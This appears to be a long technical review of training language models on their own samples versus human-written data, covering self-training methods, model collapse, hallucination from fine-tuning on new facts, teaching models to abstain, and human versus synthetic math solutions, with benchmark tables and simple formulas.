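STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022, is an early version for reasoning problems. It keeps the reasoning that leads the model to the known answer. When the model fails, STaR gives it the answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. In 2023 Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues presented ReST-EM, which treats sampling and retraining as the alternating steps of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) lists running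 the code, scores from a reward model and a majority vote among the model's own answers as alternatives to checking against known answers.

The loop keeps few responses to problems the model rarely solves, even though those responses would teach it the most. With eight samples per problem, a problem the model solves half the time contributes four kept responses on average, and each provides one bit of information. A problem it solves 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of contributing any, although a correct response would provide nearly seven bits. STaR gets around this by putting the answer in the prompt as a hint, which may help the model find a derivation it would almost never have sampled. The answer key then helps produce responses as well as filter them. But reasoning written to reach a known answer can be flawed even when the answer is correct.

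A recent successor, *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), trains a model to revise its own attempts. One of its experiments fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different sets of responses to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. These are the results with one attempt per puzzle:

| Source of the training responses | Correctness filter | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Own revisions | No | 52.9% |
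| Own first attempts | Yes | 55.2% |
| LLaMA-70B | Yes | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 61.7% |
| Own revisions | Yes | 63.0% |
| A copy of Qwen2.5-7B after RL | No | about 88% |

Filtering the revisions added ten percentage points and put the model's own responses slightly ahead of those from two stronger models. No person wrote any of the targets, so this isn't evidence about human responses. The paper counts the last row as on-policy data and takes it as a sign that on-policy data is better. But it would be odd to treat the RL-trained copy in that row as the same model, because RL had already changed its weights in response to many checks, and even its unfiltered responses reflect the results.

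A verifier also limits what the model can learn from this loop. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses many rounds of filtered retraining and finds that filtering helps at first by reducing random error, but the model eventually converges to the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier is biased, the model ends up with the same bias.

### Gains without a check

Several recent experiments improved models by training them on their own samples, even though nobody checked the responses. Given the zero-gradient identity, each experiment must have had another source of information.

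Li and colleagues' method, SePT, samples one response per question at a temperature below 1, trains on all of them at temperature 1, and then samples again from the updated model. At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of "16:05" rises from 0.70 to about 0.805, while that of the correct answer, "16:15", falls from one in a thousand to about one in 69,000. Lowering the temperature would therefore make the model worse at this question. It helps when the model's most likely answer is right but the model too often samples a different one.

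A developer could get that benefit without training by sampling at a lower temperature, so Li and colleagues compared SePT with the untrained model at its best temperature. Their measure averages pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks. SePT raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 43.7 to 55.0 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 44.1 to 50.7. For the other seven models, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. Li and colleagues explain the extra gain by noting that a model uses the same weights for all its predictions, so sharpening its choices on some problems can change which answer it prefers on others. Their argument shows that this can happen, but also that the model can come to prefer a wrong answer.

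In a control with both temperatures set to 1 throughout, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached only 44.6, so most of SePT's improvement depended on the temperature difference. That score is still above the untrained model's 38.2 at temperature 1, a rise the identity does not explain. Averaging the loss over tokens may have contributed by favouring responses that finish in time. Li and colleagues also report the checkpoint with the best benchmark average, so the benchmarks' answer keys slightly influenced which checkpoint was chosen.

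The other control fixed the final checkpoint in advance and used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A model trained on samples it generated as it learned solved 65.0% of the problems on one attempt, compared with 40.7% for a model trained on samples from the frozen initial model. With eight attempts, the figures were 87.6% and 85.2%, so the models differed mostly in how reliably they solved the problems.

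When Li and colleagues sampled both generators at the same temperature, 49.4% of the trained generator's responses were correct, compared with 37.2% of the initial one's. But the share of responses with a readable final answer also rose, from 81% to 95%. If the additional readable answers were correct as often as the initial model's readable answers, they account for about half of the improvement. Much of the gain from SePT therefore came from the model learning to finish its answers and state them in the expected form.

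Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, didn't even use questions. They let small base models write freely from a start-of-text marker, collected about five million tokens, and trained on that fixed text for 40 passes. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on several reasoning and code benchmarks, though some of the gains on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) faded with further training. Training on the same amount of general pretraining text from a public collection didn't produce the mathematics gains. Under the same procedure, LLaMA-3.2-1B didn't improve at mathematics and got worse at code.

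Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that such training brings out latent abilities when the text is compatible with the model. For the Qwen student, its own text worked best, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from the stronger but differently trained Qwen3-8B helped less, and LLaMA's text often did harm. Average probability didn't explain the ranking. At a temperature of 1.25, the Qwen and LLaMA texts were about equally improbable under the student but had very different effects. This is further evidence against using perplexity to decide what a model can learn from. However, the researchers didn't measure how the different texts changed the model's weights, so "compatible" is so far mostly a name for the pattern.

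The source of the information is less clear here than in SePT. At temperatures of 0.75 and 1.25, the samples follow a different distribution from the model's own. At 1.0 the two match at first, but the model changes during training while the text stays the same, and 40 passes are enough for it to learn chance patterns in the sample. The gains did depend on the model family, which suggests that they came from what the Qwen models had learned in pretraining.

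### A comparison with curated solutions

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) directly compares self-generated data with human-curated data. The method starts from short topic labels such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question with a rationale and an answer. It then solves the question again without seeing that answer, both in the original wording and in a paraphrase, and discards the question unless the answers agree. It also discards questions that it already answers consistently. The model then trains by self-distillation on its own samples. A teacher copy has the rationale and answer in its prompt, while the student copy has only the question. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

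For comparison, they trained the same Gemma 4 models on curated questions and reference solutions, either by SFT or by putting the solution in the teacher's prompt. People selected these solutions but did not necessarily write them. The table gives average benchmark scores with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Untrained | SFT on curated solutions | Curated solutions in the teacher's prompt | Self-generated data in the teacher's prompt |
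|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, no thinking | 38.3 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 |
| E2B, thinking | 58.4 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| E4B, no thinking | 46.1 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| E4B, thinking | 71.3 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 |

Self-generated data did better than SFT on curated solutions in three of the four settings and about equally well in the other. But that comparison changes both the training method and the data. With the method held constant, as in the last two columns, the curated solutions were ahead by one or two points without thinking and slightly behind with thinking. Curated data still did better on some tasks, such as GSM8K, where SFT on curated solutions raised the smaller model's score from 72.7% to 83.6%, compared with 80.9% for self-generated data.

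Most of the gain came from the extra context in the teacher's prompt. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the smaller model's score without thinking rose from 37.5% to 47.7%. Without a rationale or answer in that prompt, the score reached only 40.6%, and material from a different problem did no better. Without either filter, it reached 42.7%. A model that has just written a problem, its solution and its answer can predict each step better than one given only the problem, and the training passes that advantage on.

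The improvement still looks like elicitation. The untrained model already scored 69.9% on MMLU when allowed to think, and self-training added only 1.2 points. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has, and that an error the model makes consistently will pass the method's filter. The researchers also introduced some human information by choosing topic labels to cover the benchmarks' subjects.

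### The Thinking Machines test

Thinking Machines came closer to testing the identity. They took prompts from a general instruction-following dataset, sampled responses from Qwen3-32B at temperature 1, and fine-tuned the same model on those responses without filtering them or adding context. At every practical learning rate, the model got worse at following instructions.

Their explanation is that the gradient is zero only on average. Any batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the update moves the weights slightly. The samples then no longer come from the current model, and the training has become off-policy. In the train example, a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing no "16:15", in which case the update makes the correct answer even rarer. If the batch does contain one, that response makes up at least 1% of the batch, ten times its true share.

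The damage isn't inevitable in theory. Li and colleagues show that when the samples come from a frozen copy of the model, the expected gradient pulls the learner back toward that copy if it has drifted. Damage requires random errors large enough to outweigh this pull, and that depends on the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that a declining learning rate could stop the deterioration, although the model didn't recover before training ended. The contrast with SePT also has more to do with the conditions than with the use of the model's own samples. SePT sampled at a lower temperature, and its largest gain was on a model that often failed to finish its answers, whereas Qwen3-32B had already had extensive post-training and had more capability to lose.

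### Repeated loops and model collapse

The same random errors become more serious when each generation of a model learns from the last. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. In ten rolls, a 2 may never come up. If someone then reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2, however many times it is rolled and reweighted.

According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a model trained in such a loop on only synthetic data eventually produces only one outcome. The chance that a particular outcome is the one that remains equals its original probability. In the train example, 70% of runs would end with a model that always answers "16:05", 29.9% with one that always answers "15:35", and 0.1% with one that always answers "16:15". The average probability of each answer across many runs stays the same, in agreement with the zero-gradient identity,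 even though each run loses all its variety.

Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known as model collapse in 2024. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), they found an early stage in which errors accumulate and a late one in which rare events disappear permanently, both in a language model and in simpler models. Alemohammad and colleagues had studied "self-consuming" loops in 2023. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), they found that quality or diversity declines unless every generation gets enough fresh real data.

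Later work found that the risk of model collapse depends on whether earlier data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that, for a sequence of linear models, test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if synthetic data replaces the previous data, but stays below a fixed limit if real and synthetic data accumulate. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses that attribute the most severe forms of collapse to strong assumptions.

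A bounded average error doesn't guarantee that rare responses survive. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, recall an earlier result in which old data stays in the pool but every addition is synthetic. With high probability, the model still ends up near a single outcome or near a uniform distribution over all of them. They then study what happens when fresh human data arrives in a fixed ratio $\mu$ to the synthetic data. In the long run, the model's distribution $\theta$ follows

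$$\dot\theta = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\tau(\theta)$ is the distribution after the temperature setting, $\theta_0$ is the human distribution and $\varepsilon$ is the training error. The term with $\mu$ pulls the model back toward the human data.

One of their intermediate results gives a lower bound on the probability of rare responses. With no training error, a response that people give with probability $\delta$ eventually keeps a probability of nearly $\mu\delta/(1+\mu)$ or more. If people answer "16:15" once in a thousand times, equal amounts of human and synthetic data keep its probability at about one in 2,000 or higher. With 1% human data, the bound falls to one in 100,000. This helps to reconcile some apparently conflicting claims, because a small share of human data can keep a response from vanishing but still leave it too rare to matter.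 *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis that analyses Gaussian distributions, argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference, while Marchi and colleagues cite evidence that small fixed proportions don't prevent collapse.

The condition in Marchi and colleagues' main theorem requires much more human data than earlier bounds did, but it is sufficient, not necessary. For the three responses about the train at temperature 1, meeting it would take about two million human responses for every synthetic one. Yet in that case, the same equation without training error shows that any positive ratio of human to synthetic responses brings the model back to the human distribution. So the theorem is little help in deciding how much human text a developer should buy.

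These loops are also quite different from ordinary fine-tuning, which usually starts from a pretrained model and runs for a few rounds, often with a filter. But ordinary fine-tuning can also cause a model to lose rare material. Alemohammad and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, a model with a public training set, on its own unprompted text. The number of tested pretraining passages it could complete word for word fell from about 540 to about 34, while its benchmark scores held steady or rose. They see this as a benefit for privacy. Their tests measured exact recall and general benchmark performance, so it is unclear whether the model also lost facts.

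Marchi and colleagues note that "human data" in their analysis means data from any fixed outside distribution. This data prevents collapse because it doesn't change as the model changes, and stored samples from the original model would do the same. But those samples would hold the model to its original abilities and couldn't supply a response that the original model never gave.

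## Facts the model does not know

A model that doesn't know a fact can still guess, and the guess can be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

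Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and guesses uniformly among 365 days. After 253 guesses, it has probably named the right day at least once, so by the pass@k test the answer is within the model's accessible support. But the model names every other day just as often, so nobody could learn the birthday from its guesses.

Identifying someone's birthday among 365 days takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. A person who knows the date can supply all of them by stating it. They can also check the model's guesses, but each "no" rules out only one day, so this takes about 183 checks on average even if the model never repeats a date. Even if the birthday were already narrowed to autumn, identifying it would still take about 6.5 bits.

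A model can deduce some facts it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody could determine from the training data, with systematic ones, such as the results of calculations. For example, a model can calculate that someone born on 9 October 1990 was born on a Tuesday. A human-written response that states the day saves the model this calculation but adds no information.

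A fact can also be in the pretraining data without the model knowing it. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a base model hallucinates, assuming its probabilities match the statistics of its training text. For example, Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the data, the model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. So a human response may add something useful even when it repeats a fact from pretraining.

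### What happens when a model learns new facts

Most later work on this starts from an experiment that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran on Google's PaLM 2-S model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used questions like "Where is Paris located?", with answers from Wikidata, a public database. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question.

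They called a fact highly known if the most likely answer was right with every prompt, and maybe known if it was right with only some. If only random samples were ever right, the fact was weakly known, and if all 170 answers were wrong, it was unknown. About 36% of the facts were unknown. The line between weakly known and unknown is rough. A model that picked birthdays at random would guess the right day at least once in 170 tries about 37% of the time, and the birthday would then count as known. One of their weakly known facts is that a certain man is a journalist, which a model could easily guess.

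They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, so SFT can put new facts into a model. But as it learned the unknown facts, it got worse at answering questions about other facts. The table shows how accurately models trained on a single category answered test questions that did not appear in training.

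| Training facts | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best stopping point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got wrong 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before. Across all the training mixtures, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned. Accuracy fell less on types of question that weren't in the training set. Stopping training early avoided nearly all the harm, but largely because the model hadn't yet learned the new facts. The most useful training facts were the ones the model half knew, which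 fits the idea that SFT is better at eliciting facts than at adding them.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy didn't fall when they left out the unknown facts.

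They also prevented most of the damage. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy. Then, while the model learned the new facts, they penalised it for moving its predictions away from the copy's. Accuracy on other known facts fell by only about two points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. (They call this self-distillation too, but the frozen copy has no demonstration in its prompt.) Training only the model's attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. So the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found comes from ordinary SFT, and other ways of teaching new facts can avoid much of it.

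### The argument that demonstrations teach a model to make things up

Before these experiments, Goldberg (2023) presented an argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose a person answers a question about someone's birthday with "9 October". If the model already has this fact, SFT teaches it to answer from the facts it has. If it doesn't, at best it memorises this one date. Worse, it may generalise and learn to answer any question about a birthday with a date, even when it doesn't have the fact. The person can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. When the model instead trains on scored answers of its own, invented dates mostly score badly, so it can learn to answer only when it has the fact.

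Whether it does learn this depends on the scoring. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so RL would encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks score answers this way. If a wrong answer costs $c$ and abstaining earns 0, guessing pays only when the model's chance of being right is above

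$$p = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Abstaining is better than a random birthday guess if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 1/364. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, the penalty has to be above 2/3. Goldberg suggests a scheme like this, but points out that RL can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so the model may first need some demonstrations of abstaining.

Goldberg's argument is about questions that the model has to answer from memory. A reader of his essay objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models trained with SFT hallucinated less than those trained with RL. But OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where Goldberg expects SFT to work well.

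Gekhman and colleagues tested part of the argument by replacing the answers to unknown training questions, which made up half of the training set, with "I don't know". The new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the original model answered everything and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model had also learned to abstain on some questions it could have answered.

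The closest test with human-written responses is in *Stick to What You Know* by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), who used 3,468 prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. They split each answer into separate claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim with the help of a stronger model, and had Qwen3-4B-Base answer each question twice. A claim counted as known if the answers to at least two questions supported it and the answers to no more than two contradicted it. By this measure, the model already knew 79% of the factual claims. The other claims, about a fifth, were new to it, or at least it could not recall them reliably.

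They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in the share of the answers' factual claims that were known. The stronger model did the rewriting, so these targets were edited human answers. Afterwards they asked each model for short biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Supported share of all claims |
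|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This is probably because, in the first training set, the model knew the facts wherever the target gave an answer and often didn't know them wherever the target was a refusal. In the other sets, the targets often asserted things the model didn't know, so that pattern was much weaker. This is good evidence for Schulman and Goldberg's argument, although it comes from one small model and one dataset.

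Removing claims the model didn't know from the human training answers led to fewer unsupported claims, but also fewer supported ones. A model trained on the original answers refused only four of the 500 biographies and made about 5,100 supported and 9,000 unsupported claims. After Becker and colleagues removed the unknown claims, a model trained on the edited answers refused 252 and made about 2,600 supported and 2,000 unsupported claims. They also tried replacing the human answers to factual questions with the base model's own unchecked answers. This didn't help at all, because those answers also contain confident guesses. A model's own answers can teach it to abstain only if something separates the guesses from what it knows.

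### Interference as another explanation

Kaplan and colleagues give a different explanation for why SFT on new facts does harm. They invented a large number of places and taught a model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If SFT simply taught the model to assert things it didn't know, both kinds should have done similar damage. But accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million facts about places with realistic names, and by at most four with the identifiers.

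With 10,000 facts, they also tested names that were part realistic and part random. The more the model's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities, the more it forgot, with losses rising from 2.1 to 10.3 points. They explain this with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the model learns that a new place $x$ is in country $a$. The score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ then changes by

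$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_x, k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_x$ and $k_h$ are the internal representations of the two places, and $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions for the two countries. $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two places' representations overlap. If Bergadena and Milan have similar representations, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's prediction for Milan toward Greece. A random identifier's representation barely overlaps with Milan's, so learning about it has little effect on that prediction.

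This is strong evidence that interference makes models forget facts, but it doesn't refute Schulman and Goldberg's argument, which is mainly about what a model does when it has no answer. The test questions were all about facts the model had known. A habit of guessing might also generalise only to names that resemble those in training, which would produce much the same results. Both explanations could be right, since a model could forget that Milan is in Italy because of interference and still invent a stranger's birthday because it has learned to always answer.

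### What a model's own answers show

A developer can teach a model to abstain without knowing the correct answers, because the model's own samples can indicate where it is uncertain. If it gives three different dates when asked three times for someone's birthday, that suggests it is guessing. *KARL* (2026) describes an existing method, R-Tuning, which samples several answers to each question and changes the target to "I don't know" where the model seems uncertain. Models know different things, so developers have to make new labels for each one. A person writing demonstrations without access to the model couldn't supply these labels.

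*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the probability a model gives its own answer to decide when the model should abstain, without an answer key. The paper reports that this method is competitive with a version trained with labels. Such signals miss errors that the model makes consistently. *REIN* (2026) also notes that an estimate of what a model knows depends on how one samples, as does the model's accessible support.

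### Why one statement is often not enough

If the developer wants the model to learn Mia's birthday, stating it once may not work. SFT on "Mia was born on 9 October" makes the date more likely after "Mia was born on", but the loss does not guarantee that the model will recall it in a different context, such as when a user asks "When should I send Mia a card?"

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people, and tested them on questions about the rest. The models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when each biography had one wording, and over 96.6% when each had five wordings and shuffled sentences. But when the questions were mixed in with the biographies from the start, one wording was enough for over 85%. Practice at answering questions about some people can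 therefore largely replace paraphrases about the others, at least if it happens while the model is learning the facts.

Paraphrases add no information to the 8.5 bits in the birthday. They only help the model use the fact in more contexts, so a person can state it once and a machine can reword it. Even crude variation may help. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) replace random tokens in the input but keep the original tokens as targets, which turns one text into many training examples with almost no extra work. They propose this for manuals and technical documents, which seldom repeat a fact.

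The model can also write the variations itself. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models generate their own study material from source documents and then trained them on it. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 66% on factual questions based on Wikipedia, compared with roughly 16% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions about financial documents, it scored 26%, compared with about 10%. This training data is hard to classify as human or self-generated, because the model wrote the study material but took the facts from documents in its prompt, most of which people had written.

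### Questions a model writes about a document

A common way to produce such material is to have a model write questions about a document and answer them from the text. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the source these questions reach. They had Qwen models generate 65,000 questions and other requests about ten patients' records, which totaled about 114,000 tokens, and used a larger Qwen model to find the passages each request relied on. Between 14% and 24% of the text was never used. Coverage grew quickly at first, but then the models kept returning to the same passages.

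The problem is clearer in a table of 600 cells, where each cell holds a separate fact. After generating 5,000 factual questions, the model had asked about 504 cells. Choosing a cell at random for each question would probably have covered all 600. Other types of prompt did much worse. Requests for summaries covered 385 cells, but nearly half of the requests had no support in the table, and requests for creative questions covered none. A developer who wants the model to learn the whole table can't assume that more questions, or more varied ones, will cover it.

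Presentation also affects which questions a model generates. When Alimaskina and colleagues put a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above an unremarkable paragraph, the share of questions about it rose from 25% to 36%. In another test, they scattered a meaningless block of web markup through a set of research papers, and on average 62% of the questions were about the markup. They didn't train models on these questions, so it isn't clear how much a model would fail to learn as a result. But even a clearly stated fact gets none of the benefit of rewording if no question covers it.

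Assigning each question to a particular sentence in advance cut the share of questions about the markup from 62% to 17.5%. But these questions can miss facts that a reader has to piece together from several sentences.

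## Human-written solutions to reasoning problems

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, but when it fails at a mathematics problem, it may still be able to carry out every step of the solution. A correct worked solution shows how the steps fit together, which a model could learn by imitation. In experiments, however, small models have often learned less from human solutions than from solutions written by another model, including some that end in the wrong answer.

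### What a finished solution leaves out

People usually write up a solution after finding it and leave out the failed attempts. For example, one Countdown puzzle is to make 68 from the numbers 23, 63, 79 and 51. The finished solution is one line, (63 − 23) + (79 − 51) = 68. One of the prompts in *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025) includes a longer solution with two failed attempts, 79 − (63 − 51) = 67 and (79 + 51) − (63 + 23) = 44, before the correct 40 + 28 = 68.

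SFT on the one-line version makes "63 − 23" more likely as the first thing the model writes. But there are 36 possible first moves (six pairs of numbers, and six ways to combine each pair), and nothing in the puzzle marks this one as right. The person found it by trying others. On a new puzzle, the model would have to do that search internally before writing its first token. If it can't, it has mostly learned to state a first move with confidence. This is close to Goldberg's argument about birthdays, because the model is trained to state something that the writer knew and it doesn't. In the longer version, the person tries a combination, compares the result with the target number and goes back if it's wrong, which is a procedure the model can copy.

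Human solutions may also be hard to learn from because the model assigns their steps low probability. A mathematician who writes "by symmetry" may skip several lines of algebra that the model needs to write out. Chandra and colleagues' experiments are mainly about this second problem, and they don't test whether adding the missing search to human solutions would help.

### Human solutions and a stronger model's solutions

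Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned small base models on human and synthetic solutions to the competition problems in MATH, the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the short Python tasks in MBPP, and Countdown, which has no human solutions. The human solutions were all correct. For the synthetic ones, they sampled 64 solutions to each problem from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger instruction-tuned model, and kept at most one that ended in the right answer and at most one that ended in a wrong answer. In some experiments, they also had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions.

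The table shows each model's best test score during training. For comparison, the third column gives the untrained model's score with four worked examples in its prompt, where this was measured.

| Task | Model | Four examples, no training | Human solutions | Synthetic, right answer | Synthetic, wrong answer | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
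| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% | – |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | – | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 56% | 52% | 53% | – |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% | – |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% | – |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 70% | 70% | 69% | – |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22% | 29% | 26% | 28% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |
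| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28% | 47% | 45% | 46% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6% | – | 36% | 16% | – |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | – | 38% | 21% | – |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | – | 34% | 18% | – |

Human solutions came last in most of the comparisons that included them. Averaged over five training runs, Gemma-2-2B scored 16.2% on MATH with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer solutions from a larger model and 22.3% with right-answer ones. The human set was also the largest, with 7,500 solutions compared with about 6,000 in each synthetic set. But the synthetic sets left out problems for which the larger model never produced the required kind of solution, so the right-answer set probably contained fewer of the hardest problems.

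For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, training on all 7,500 human solutions to MATH problems gave the same score as putting four examples in the prompt. The human solutions seem to have brought out an existing ability and added little to it. Training on synthetic solutions gave a higher score than the four examples, but these are all single-attempt scores, which aren't enough to show that the training created a new skill.

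Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception on mathematics. Before fine-tuning, it solved 53% of the MATH problems and 69% of the GSM8K problems without examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on human solutions raised its MATH score to 56%, and no synthetic set did better, not even those written by much larger Qwen models. But on MBPP, it scored far lower with human solutions than with any synthetic set.

### Why wrong answers can still help

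A solution with a wrong final answer can contain mostly correct reasoning. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are 9 possible programmes. One of the synthetic solutions correctly split the problem into three cases, but counted six possibilities instead of three in two of the cases and got 15. Another reached the correct total of 9, but by counting the same case three times.

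Chandra and colleagues read twenty solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT, ten with correct final answers and ten with wrong ones. Four of the correct-answer solutions had flawed reasoning, while six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor mistakes. So the final answer is a rough guide to what a model would learn from a solution.

Correctness still matters, especially on Countdown, where one mistake usually makes the result wrong. There, training on right-answer solutions led to about twice the accuracy of training on wrong-answer ones. In another experiment, the researchers had the larger model write thoroughly bad solutions, including one that used the square root of the number of lemons in a lemonade recipe. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these and right-answer solutions to MATH problems. Its best score fell from 23% with no bad solutions to 18% when a quarter were bad, 14% at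 half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were bad. The untrained model scored 12% without examples.

### How much depends on distance from the model

Chandra and colleagues argue that human solutions gave weak results mainly because they are too far from what the model would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH problems and about 0.57 on the synthetic ones. But the thoroughly bad solutions had a similarly low loss of 0.59 and made the model worse, so closeness to what the model would write can't be enough by itself.

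The paraphrasing experiment tests the explanation more directly, because the paraphrases follow the same logical steps as the human solutions. On MATH, they raised Gemma-2-2B's best score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. But they reduced average perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, which for a 200-token solution is a drop from about 400 bits of surprisal to 391. So small a change probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. The smaller model's gain is also only 15 problems out of 500, which could be partly chance.

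Formatting might account for some of it. In the one paraphrase that Chandra and colleagues print, the larger model added a line beginning "Final Answer". Their test prompt requires such a line. If most of the paraphrases have it and the original solutions don't, the paraphrases also teach the model to state its answer where the scorer will find it. GSM8K's human solutions are also unusual in that they interrupt sentences with calculator annotations, such as "2/2=1" in double angle brackets.

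There is also evidence that lower perplexity doesn't always make a better training set. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Mistral-7B scored 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step solutions with a perplexity of 2.09, but 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers, which had a lower perplexity of 1.96. The paper proposes putting one of the model's own answers to a different question in the prompt when measuring perplexity, so that the measure depends more on whether the response matches the model's usual style. This measure ranked the two sets correctly. Other models wrote both sets, so the result concerns how to measure closeness, not human solutions in particular.

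Most of Chandra and colleagues' synthetic solutions came from a stronger model, so their results mainly compare human demonstrations with machine-written ones. In a few runs, however, models trained on their own solutions to MATH problems. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% after training on its own solutions that reached the right answer, of which there were only 1,295, and 17% after training on human solutions. The corresponding scores were 23% and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% and 56% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. These differences are too small to rank the two sources with confidence, but there is no sign that these models learned much from human solutions that they couldn't have learned from their own filtered samples. All the models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

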